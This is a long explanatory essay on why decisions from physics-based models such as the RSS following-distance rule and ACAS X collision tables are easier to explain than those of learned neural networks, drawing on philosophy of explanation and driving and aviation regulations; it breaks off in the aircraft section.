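# Why decisions from physics-based models are easy to explain and decisions from learned models are hard: cases from driving and clinical triage

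## Two ways to reach a decision, and what it takes to explain one

Cars, aircraft and hospitals rely on computer models for decisions such as when to brake, which way to turn and which patient a doctor should see first. Some of these models are physics-based. Their equations describe how named physical quantities affect one another, so anyone with the inputs and the assumptions can deduce the output. Others are learned functions, whose numerical parameters a computer has set by reducing their error on example data. A common view, which some philosophers and physicists dispute, is that deducing a decision from physics also explains it, while a particular output of a learned model may have no simple explanation.

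The dispute matters in practice for safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, the environment or property. A safety-critical decision is one that such a system makes, or helps a person make, and that could cause such harm if it is wrong. After a crash or a missed diagnosis, people will ask why the system did what it did, and engineers will use the answer to decide what to repair.

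### One stone, two predictions

Suppose someone wants to know how long a stone takes to fall 22 metres. Near the ground a falling body gains speed at a nearly constant rate, g, of about 9.81 metres per second every second. A stone released from rest therefore moves at speed gt after t seconds. Its average speed over the fall is half that, so the distance it covers is h = ½gt². Solving for the time gives

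t = √(2h/g)

and for 22 metres the answer is 2.12 seconds.

The other method uses only a table of past drops and no mechanics. The drops took 1.01 seconds from 5 metres, 1.43 from 10, 1.75 from 15, 2.02 from 20 and 2.26 from 25. The straight line that fits these five points with the smallest total squared error is t = 0.767 + 0.0618h. For 22 metres it gives 2.13 seconds, which differs from the formula's result by a hundredth of a second.

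The two methods reach nearly the same answer for different reasons. A person using the formula can explain the 2.12 seconds by pointing to its premises, meaning the laws, assumptions and measured values from which the output follows. The height is 22 metres, g is 9.81 m/s², the stone started from rest and the air hardly slowed it. Doubling the height multiplies the time by √2, whatever the height was. On the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², the same fall takes 5.21 seconds. The premises also show where the formula will fail, for instance with a feather, which air slows considerably.

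A person using the line can reply only that 22 times 0.0618, plus 0.767, is 2.13, and that 0.0618 and 0.767 fitted the five drops best. If the height doubles to 44 metres, the line gives 3.49 seconds, which is half a second too long. The line has no term for gravity, because every drop in the table happened on Earth, so it still gives 2.13 seconds for a 22-metre drop on the Moon.

A fitted line can be more accurate than a formula. If the table had recorded shuttlecocks, the line would have made better predictions than the formula because it would have accounted for the effect of the air without anyone having to model it. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) similarly observe in *Explainable AI* that Galileo's model of constant gravity was less accurate for real falling objects than Aristotle's approach, which was based on density. But Galileo's model had captured a principle, and later physicists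 could add wind resistance to it.

### What people want when they ask why

People who ask "why?" may want different kinds of explanation, and a good answer to one request can be useless for another. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, separates explanations of a model's construction (who built it, for what purpose, on which data) from explanations of its structure and capabilities (how it works, what it can and cannot do). Both differ from an explanation of why the model produced a particular output and not another.

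All of these are easy for the fitted line. Somebody dropped stones from five heights and chose the line that best fit the results. The line adds 0.0618 seconds for each metre, and it is unreliable far outside the range from 5 to 25 metres. Calculating the answer for 22 metres takes one multiplication and one addition. With a network of millions of parameters, the builders can still document the data and the training, and testers can chart its behaviour over thousands of cases. Neither explains why the network made a particular learned inference (one output for one new input), which is usually what a doctor with a patient in the room wants to know.

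Sarkar compares such an explanation to lossy compression. Anything short of the full list of parameters and internal values leaves something out, and because people can take in only so much, explanations have to leave out more as models grow. Many methods produce after-the-fact explanations, in which a separate procedure accounts for an output the model has already given. Feature attribution, for example, assigns each input a numerical share of the output. An after-the-fact explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output, rather than something merely plausible.

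A faithful explanation of a model may explain nothing about the world. A line fitted to the fall times of stones predicts a longer fall from higher up because its slope, 0.0618, is positive. That explains the line's prediction, but not why the stone takes longer to fall. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap. Checking a model's reliability means comparing its outputs with what happened, and checking an explanation's faithfulness means comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows how the phenomenon works.

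In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training, but they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. These markers correlated with the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The after-the-fact explanations had accurately shown what the networks relied on, but they highlighted markers and cloudy lung tissue in the same way. To tell which features were signs of disease, a reader needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

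Oh and Jin then consider the hardest case for their view, a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models could produce identical outputs through different internal processes, only one of which resembles the process in nature. No test of outputs or of faithfulness would tell them apart. A scientist would need independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

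*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a more favourable view of after-the-fact explanations. A readable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, simplifies the world, and an after-the-fact explanation simplifies the model. The paper argues that both keep their scientific value despite being inexact, provided their users know where they are wrong. This conflicts less with Oh and Jin's position than it seems to, because they accept that a faithful explanation, read alongside existing theory, can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, though they deny that it can confirm one.

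### Two philosophical accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science had argued about explanation for decades before anyone asked it of neural networks. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out what became the standard starting point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* still treats Hempel's version as the most detailed and influential. In it an explanation is an argument. The premises are general laws together with statements of particular conditions, and the conclusion is a sentence describing the thing to be explained. Hempel and Oppenheim impose four requirements:

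- The conclusion must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must actually need them.
- Observation or experiment must be able, at least in principle, to test the premises.
- The premises must be true.

The fall time fits this pattern. The law of constant acceleration, with the height and the release from rest as conditions, yields 2.12 seconds. That law, Galileo's law of free fall, can be explained the same way, by deriving it from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation and the mass and radius of the Earth. Strictly, the example fails the requirement that the premises be true, because air slows every real stone a little. In practice, we soften the conclusion to "about 2.12 seconds" and add the premise that drag on a stone is small over such a distance.

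Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the event is already known to have happened. In their example, saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed does not adequately explain the accident, because nobody could have predicted it from that alone. The statement leaves out the laws and most of the conditions needed to predict the accident.

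However, a deduction can meet all four requirements without explaining its conclusion. A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow of 17.3 metres when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, but one can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, and nobody thinks that the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres high. Similarly, someone who drops the stone down a well and times its fall at 2.12 seconds can deduce that the well is 22 metres deep, but the time is not the reason for the depth.

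The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation handles this. Roughly, one thing explains another if changing the first from outside, while leaving alone everything else that affects the second, would change the second. Cutting a flagpole in half would halve its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by shading more of the ground would not change the pole. Explanations therefore rest on counterfactuals, which are statements of what the outcome would have been if a particular thing had been different. A model that supports counterfactuals is called a causal model. It gives the result of changing a quantity from outside, as well as which quantities occur together.

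Counterfactuals about a model are easy to confuse with counterfactuals about the world. If we enter 44 instead of 22, the fitted line's output rises to 3.49 seconds. This is correct about the line, but the stone would actually take 3.00 seconds. Experiments like this are easy to run on any learned model and give exact results about the model, but the model's outputs alone can't show whether those results hold in the world.

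### How a learned model gets its parameters

The line has two parameters, a number of seconds to start from and a number of seconds for each metre. A computer can find them by trial and correction:

1. Start with arbitrary values, say zero for both. The line then gives 0 seconds for every height.
2. Measure the error. Subtract each answer from the recorded time, square the difference and take the average over the five drops. This average, which researchers call the loss, begins at 3.06.
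3. Work out for each parameter whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the loss. At the start, increasing either one helps.
4. Move both a little in the helpful direction and return to step 2, until the loss stops falling.

The parameters settle at 0.767 and 0.0618, and the loss at about 0.0025. A neural network is a learned model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. It gets its parameters through the same kind of loop, but instead of two it has millions or billions, as the National Academies note.

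Nothing in the loop depends on what a parameter stands for. The 0.767 is where a straight line has to start to run close to five points that lie on a curve. It is in seconds, but it is not a real fall time, since a stone takes no time to fall zero distance. Physicists also get g from measurements, but the same g appears in other experiments. A pendulum one metre long swings back and forth in 2.01 seconds because g is 9.81, so a person can check g without dropping anything. The 0.767 cannot be checked this way because no other experiment yields it.

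Large networks are even harder to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts electrons, which have mass and spin, with the features a network forms during training, which are long lists of numbers with no evident meaning. Several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour. Nguyen also thinks there may be no short or understandable description of what such a network computes.

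A fitted parameter can still have a physical meaning. Fitting a curve of the form t = c√h to the same five drops gives c = 0.452. This curve still holds at 100 metres, where the straight line is off by more than two seconds. Vinuesa and colleagues describe methods, called symbolic regression, that search data for simple equations of this kind. Someone who knows mechanics will recognise 0.452 as √(2/g) and can recalculate it for the Moon's gravity, but someone who doesn't would not know how to adapt the formula.

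### The thesis as an argument

With these pieces in place, the common view comes out as follows.

1. To explain a decision is to give true premises from which it follows, in a form that lets a person check them and work out what would have changed the decision.
2. The premises of a physics-based model are laws, assumptions and measured values that people have named and can check separately from the decision.
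3. The deduction from those premises is usually short, or divides into steps that are.
4. So writing out the computation of a physics-based model usually explains the decision.
5. Training sets the parameters of a learned model only to reduce error, and they need not stand for anything that a person has named or can check separately.
6. In a large learned model an output depends on very many parameters at once, and there need not be a short and faithful account of how.
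7. So writing out the computation of a large learned model does not usually explain the decision. A shorter account, where one exists, takes separate work to find and to verify.

The argument is about a tendency, so a few exceptions on either side would not refute it. Its opponents dispute its starting definition, or the idea that physics-based and learned models differ in kind.

### Explanation without understanding

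In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject the definition. They argue that whether something is an explanation doesn't depend on whether a person can use it. They claim that neural networks satisfy four established accounts of explanation: by deduction from laws, by statistical laws, by causal processes and by mechanisms.

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that sorts mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, into four classes of tissue density, dense tissue being a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it matched the experts' assessments 90% of the time. An explanation of why it put an image in a particular class would list the numbers that make up the image, the layout of the network, all of its weights, and the rule that the most probable class wins. The classification follows from these by deduction.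 Networks of this design have about eleven million weights, so nobody would read the list, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is still an explanation. If one law in a deduction is replaced with twenty laws that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows. Added complexity doesn't make an argument any less an explanation, though it can make it unpleasant or impossible to understand, since understanding depends on the person as well as the argument. They use the term "interpretation" for the separate activity of making an explanation easier to understand.

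This argument is right that the common view wrongly moves from "nobody can follow it" to "it has no explanation", but two doubts remain. First, the list of weights explains why the network gave its output, but not why the tissue is dense or whether the class is correct. Second, Hempel and Oppenheim require an explanation to include general laws. Erasmus and colleagues call their premises law-like, but the weights describe a single network. Galileo's law also concerns a single body, the Earth, but it follows from Newton's laws, which apply to bodies in general. The weights follow only from a set of images and a training procedure, so explaining them means describing how the network was built.

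A defender of the thesis can also replace "explain" with "understand" and say that physics-based decisions are easy to understand and learned ones are hard. That version is probably the one that matters to someone investigating an accident.

### Different only in size

Physicists who use learned models in their research raise another objection. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) take as an axiom that learned models are no different from ordinary scientific ones "except in size". Both are functions that turn measurements into predictions, with parameters fitted to earlier measurements, but Newton's law of gravitation has one parameter and a network has many. They argue that Newton's law feels different because people can grasp its structure and connect it with what they already know about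 the world, both of which are matters of degree.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" In ML and Physics*, an earlier talk by Gambhir (2025), compares Newton's law of gravity with a neural network, both fitted to the same astronomical data. From Newton's law, but not from the network, one can tell without calculation how the force changes when a mass or a distance doubles, or when the gravitational constant changes, and see that the law breaks down as the distance approaches zero. However, the network is flexible enough to fit effects that Newton's law misses, such as those of general relativity.

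If Gambhir and colleagues are right, both physics-based and learned models can be easy or hard to explain. A learned decision tree with a few yes-or-no branches is easy to follow. A simulation of the universe based on Newtonian gravity uses only familiar laws, but the shape of a galaxy that forms in it can still be hard to explain. Sarkar adds the example of three bodies attracting one another. Newton's equations govern their motion but have no general solution that anyone can write down, so a computer has to approximate the paths step by step, and an explanation of the result has to cover those steps too.

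The falling stone example is evidence against size being the only difference. The formula has one fitted number and the line has two, a trivial difference, yet only the formula also works on the Moon. Gambhir and colleagues could reply that connection with existing knowledge, the other factor they name, accounts for this. It does, but then "except in size" understates how much that connection matters. Vinuesa and colleagues give another reason to doubt that size explains everything. People can explain how to operate a nuclear reactor or assemble an aircraft because they build the explanation from simpler steps that each make sense alone. Perhaps a model is easy to explain when it can be divided into such steps. Large physics-based models often can be, since people build them that way.

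Experiments could test some of these claims. If size determines how hard a model is to explain, a physical simulation with millions of interacting elements should be about as hard to explain as a network with millions of parameters, and a learned model with three parameters should be as easy as a textbook formula. Researchers could give people both kinds of model and ask them to predict the effect of a change or find a planted fault. The same experiment bears on the argument made by Erasmus and colleagues. If engineers who have the complete list of weights, and whatever tools they like, can trace a wrong output to its cause and correct it, the full deduction is worth having. Otherwise, calling it an explanation is mostly a choice of vocabulary. If researchers regularly found parts of trained networks that match independently measurable quantities, as 0.452 matches √(2/g), it would matter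 much less that learned parameters need not stand for anything. The results could easily differ between a braking rule and the reading of an X-ray.

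## Keeping a safe following distance: a driving decision deduced from mechanics

The mechanics behind the stone's fall time can also show when one car is following another too closely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, used it to derive a braking rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), their mathematical model of careful driving. They objected to systems developed from data alone partly because nobody can properly explain what such systems do, and wrote that "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".

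Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people should take reasonable care when doing things that could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for a car that never causes an accident, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot get away if another drives into it. The researchers started from five common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, which in its simplest form means a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane.

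### Deriving the gap

Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rule needs four more numbers:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho), the response time before the rear car starts to brake
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_max, the most braking the front car might apply

A gap is safe if the rear car avoids a collision even in the worst case these numbers allow. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min. The minimum gap follows in four steps.

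1. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ². The second term is the stone's ½gt² with a different acceleration.
2. The rear car is now moving at v_r + ρ·a. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop.
3. By the same reasoning, the front car stops after v_f²/(2·b_max).
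4. The rear car can use up the gap plus the distance that the front car covers while stopping. The gap must make up the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within the response time ρ, and must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and d is large enough that a car that starts braking within ρ of that moment will stop in time.

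In traffic, a car applies the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and follows the strictest resulting limit. An explanation can therefore also identify the vehicle the car braked for.

### Why the car braked at 38 metres

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum safe distance of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. The rear car measures a gap of only 38 metres, so it brakes, and the entire deduction can be shown to anyone who asks why.

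The front car could have braked at 8 m/s² and stopped within 25 metres. The rear car might have taken half a second to respond, during which it could have travelled 10.25 metres and accelerated to 21 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 55.1 metres, for a total of 65.4 metres. The gap plus the front car's stopping distance was only 63 metres. In the worst case, the rear car would therefore have needed 2.4 metres more than it had, and would have hit the front car at about 4.4 m/s. The rule requires a car to brake whenever the worst case ends in a collision, so the rear car braked.

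Mechanics gives the distance, but the last step, deciding to keep it, needs another premise. That premise is a policy somebody chose, that a car should always be able to cope with the worst case. The explanation holds even if the front car didn't brake, as long as it could have.

This explanation is faithful to what happened if the car's software computed d and braked because 38 is less than 40.4. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not prescribe how manufacturers implement RSS, and engineers also use such rules as guards, which are simpler components that can override a learned driving system. If a learned system had already started to brake at 45 metres for other reasons, the deduction would show that the braking was justified but not why the car braked.

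### Changing one premise at a time

The same formula shows what would have happened under different conditions. Each row below changes one number in the example and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Front car could brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car travels at 22 m/s | 52.4 m |
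| Front car travels at 18 m/s | 45.1 m |

The formula's terms also explain the size of each change. Doubling the response time adds 16.1 metres. The rear car covers 10.75 metres of that in the extra half second, and it needs the other 5.4 to stop because it starts braking at 22 m/s instead of 21.

An engineer might also ask what would have made 38 metres enough. Solving the formula for one number at a time shows that this distance would have been enough with a response time of 0.42 seconds, with brakes that guaranteed 4.2 m/s², or with a speed of 19.5 m/s behind a front car still doing 20 m/s. A manufacturer can use these results to see what it could improve and by how much.

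These counterfactuals are about the rule, but they also hold for real cars to the extent that the cars brake steadily at the stated rates. For example, a car that takes a second to respond travels further before it slows down than one that responds sooner.

### Checking the deduction

The rule is mathematical, so a computer can check the reasoning behind it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rule for cars in a single lane using KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper proves that cars obeying the rule do not collide, and the proof also applies to code generated from the model.

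But the original formula has a flaw. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) report finding it while calculating a table of gaps and simulating the cars. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. A rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if the formula predicts that it will stop behind the front car.

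If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car can brake at only 4 m/s², with everything else as in the example, the formula gives −12.2 metres, so the minimum gap is zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car during its response time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of almost 1.9 metres. The 2017 proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues noticed the problem only by running a simulation, but they could then trace it to one step of the reasoning and write a correction that covers every speed and every combination of braking rates.

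### Choosing the numbers

A person who accepts the deduction can still ask why b_max is 8, since it is not a constant of nature like g. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe it as an assumption about how hard the front car will brake, though that car may be physically able to brake harder. A higher value covers more cars but makes driving more timid. If b_max were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The minimum gap in the example would rise to 65.4 metres, and they think traffic could not flow normally then. They propose that regulators set the values.

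*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the boundary that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. But b_max isn't arbitrary in the way the fitted line's 0.767 seconds was, because it has a plain meaning and researchers can measure how often real drivers brake harder than 8 m/s². Those measurements don't determine what frequency is acceptable.

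The rear car's own braking, b_min, varies with the road, and Koopman and colleagues explain why. Friction between tyres and road limits braking, and the friction available is proportional to the force pressing the car onto the road. On a downhill slope, that force is slightly smaller, and gravity also pulls the car forward. If friction limits the two cars in the example to 4 and 8 m/s², a 5% downhill grade reduces each car's braking by about 0.5 m/s² and increases the minimum gap from 40.4 to 46.5 metres. In a bend, the tyres also have to turn the car, which leaves less grip for braking.

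So mechanics can explain b_min too, as long as someone knows the slope, the bend and the friction. Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car can determine them accurately enough. Brakes fade when they overheat and lose force when they get wet, and tyres wear. Braking depends on the surface under each tyre during the stop, not the average for that stretch of road, and one car may brake on cleared tarmac while another slides on ice half a metre to the side. The front car might have better brakes than the ones its manufacturer fitted, or hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes would allow.

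A single following distance based on the worst case would be absurdly long. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 40 metres when both have good brakes and a good surface, but about 695 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. Other drivers would not tolerate the longer gap on a dry summer day.

Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry and flat or steep with possible ice, so that engineers can prove a minimum gap for the worst case within each set. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set. They suggest that it choose by estimating probabilities, for example by expecting patches of ice after rain in freezing weather. An explanation would then start with something like "the car judged that there might be ice", followed by the usual deduction. That initial judgement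 may be harder to check than the deduction, which is as easy to check as before.

Learned models can also supply the RSS parameters. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the movements of surrounding traffic, infers values such as braking limits from the vehicles' past trajectories. This lets the values vary with the scene and makes them less cautious overall. A car that took b_max from such a model would still brake according to an easy-to-follow formula, but the only reason for using 8 instead of 7 could be that 8 fitted earlier traffic better.

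### Measured inputs

The formula also needs the gap and the two speeds, and it gives a correct answer only if those measurements are correct. Suppose the sensors measure the front car's speed as 21 m/s when it is actually 20. The minimum gap comes out at 37.8 metres instead of 40.4, so a car following at 38 metres does not brake. The deduction is still valid, so a reader who saw nothing else would find no mistake. To discover the error, an investigator would have to compare the recorded speed with another source, such as the front car's own data. Perception errors can be far worse, because the rule cannot apply to a vehicle that the system has failed to detect.

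*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where sending data back and forth adds to the response time. An extra tenth of a second increases the minimum gap in the example by 3.2 metres.

### Following distance in standards and regulations

Engineers have standardised the assumptions more than the formula. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard with a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. Models like RSS use such assumptions as premises. In April 2025 IEEE published a companion document, IEEE 3321, on applying the assumptions to particular situations and finding values for them (IEEE, 2025). According to a status report, an amendment in May 2026 added further scenarios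 and types of road user (IEEE, 2026). The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora.

According to IEEE's *Working Group Materials*, formal safety models offer "transparency and certainty" because engineers can formally verify them. Verification can establish that a model's conclusions follow from its premises, but not that the premises are true. IEEE also cautions that following IEEE 3321 does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

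Some regulations do contain explicit formulas. UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes itself within a lane. Up to 60 km/h, the car must keep a gap equal to its speed multiplied by a time from a table. The time is 1.2 seconds at 20 km/h, 1.4 at 40 and 1.6 at 60, which gives gaps of 6.7, 15.6 and 26.7 metres. RSS with the example's parameters gives similar gaps of 6.5, 16.4 and 30.2 metres.

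The RSS gaps are calculated from a response time and two braking rates, whereas the regulation lists its times without deriving them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects regulatory documents, Korea's expert said the times came from traffic rules when delegates discussed extending the regulation in 2021. A person can easily point to the table to explain why a car kept 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, but would have to turn to the history of traffic law to explain why the table specifies 1.6 seconds.

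Above 60 km/h, the regulation uses the minimum distances set by the country where the car is driving. Austria's rule for human drivers has the same aim as RSS. According to *Safety distance* on oesterreich.gv.at, a driver must be able to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The heavier penalties apply only to gaps below 0.4 seconds, which is 14 metres at 130 km/h. At that speed, RSS with the example's parameters would require 109 metres.

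Regulation 157 also has a formula for slower cars that cut in, and this one does follow from mechanics. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² takes v²/(2 × 6) metres to remove that speed. Dividing this distance by v gives the first term of the formula, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before braking. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. If the automated car hits a vehicle that cut in 15 metres ahead at that speed, its manufacturer can't claim that the collision was unavoidable, provided that the other car held its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

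But regulators mostly specify results and leave the method to the manufacturer. Regulation 157 itself requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close. The approval tests include a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² or more. The regulation doesn't prescribe how the car should decide to brake, so a learned system could pass.

The UN's newer rules go further in this direction. In June 2026, a UNECE forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft Regulation 185, will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation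 on Automated Driving Systems* describes the central requirement as driving at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* includes the remarks. A manufacturer could put a braking formula and its proof into a safety case, but it would also have to defend the proof's premises.

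Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a driver fails to, is standard on almost all new cars in the United States. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily promised to fit it, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Following a 2021 law, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued a stricter, binding rule in May 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The rule requires systems to work at up to 90 miles per hour and to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests.

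On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justifies the delay on the grounds that current systems do not reliably avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

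Mechanics explains part of the difficulty at high speed. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres from 45 miles per hour and 101 metres from 90, so the system must recognise the danger from much further away. Mechanics does not explain the difficulty in low light, when the system has to recognise a pedestrian who is barely visible. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms, because unexpected braking can itself cause a crash. A system that brakes on weaker evidence will hit fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often, and regulators will have to decide how much unnecessary braking to accept.

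## Aircraft collision avoidance: one decision as a physical model, a table and a neural network

A system that advises pilots in the last minute before a possible collision has to weigh many possible futures, because the other pilot might climb, descend or turn, and a needless manoeuvre can itself cause a collision. It can't plan for a single worst case, as the following-distance rule does by assuming that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Researchers have built one such system in three forms that give nearly the same advice: a model of aircraft motion with penalties attached, a very large table, and a set of small neural networks.

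Large airliners now carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which engineers wrote as a set of rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe its main steps in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity. If they will soon come too close, it projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that leaves enough room. In their example, the required gap is 400 feet, and the mildest sufficient advisory is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

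A pilot could easily follow that explanation. But the full system has many more rules, such as those for handling poor tracking data and reversing earlier advice. Engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the collision risk or the number of alerts. TCAS also issued more needless alerts as air traffic grew.

### From a model of motion to a table

Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family that includes ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones. Instead of writing rules, its designers described how aircraft move and what they wanted to avoid, and had a computer work out the advice. Their description is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. For the sideways advice of ACAS Xu, it has four parts:

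- The state consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.
- The actions are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict", which requires no turn.
- The motion model gives the probability of each possible next state. The intruder accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
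- The costs are large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer finds the best action for every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. In a toy version with only vertical movement, the intruder is level with one's own aircraft or a whole number of steps above or below it. Each second, the intruder has a 25% chance of drifting up one step and a 25% chance of drifting down one step, and otherwise keeps its height. The system can wait without penalty, or order a climb or descent of one step for a penalty of 1. If the aircraft are level at the moment of closest approach, they collide, and the penalty is 100.

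1. With one second left and the intruder level, waiting means a 50% chance of collision and an expected cost of 50. Descending reduces the chance to 25%, for an expected cost of 1 + 25 = 26. Climbing is equally good, so the computer enters 26 in the table.
2. If the intruder is one step above, descending rules out a collision and costs 1, whereas waiting has an expected cost of 25. If it is two steps above, waiting is safe and costs nothing.
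3. With two seconds left, the computer reuses those results. If the intruder is level, waiting leaves it level half the time and one step away half the time, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 26 + 0.5 × 1 = 13.5. Descending costs 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 26 = 8.
4. The computer repeats this for every height and every earlier second.

| Seconds left | Intruder level | One step above | Two steps above |
|---|---|---|---|
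| 1 | climb or descend, 26 | descend, 1 | wait, 0 |
| 2 | climb or descend, 8 | descend, 1.25 | wait, 0.25 |
| 3 | climb or descend, 3.69 | descend, 1.44 | wait, 0.44 |
| 4 | wait, 2.56 | descend, 1.59 | wait, 0.59 |

In flight, ACAS X only has to look up the current state in its table. Because its sensors are imperfect, it looks up several possible states and averages their scores, weighted by how likely each state is.

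### What the lowest expected cost explains

In the last row of the table, with four seconds left, the system orders a descent if the intruder is one step above but waits if it is exactly level, even though that position is more dangerous. An engineer could truthfully explain the choice to wait by saying that waiting had an expected cost of 2.56 and descending 2.75. Anyone can check this explanation, but a pilot would learn very little from it.

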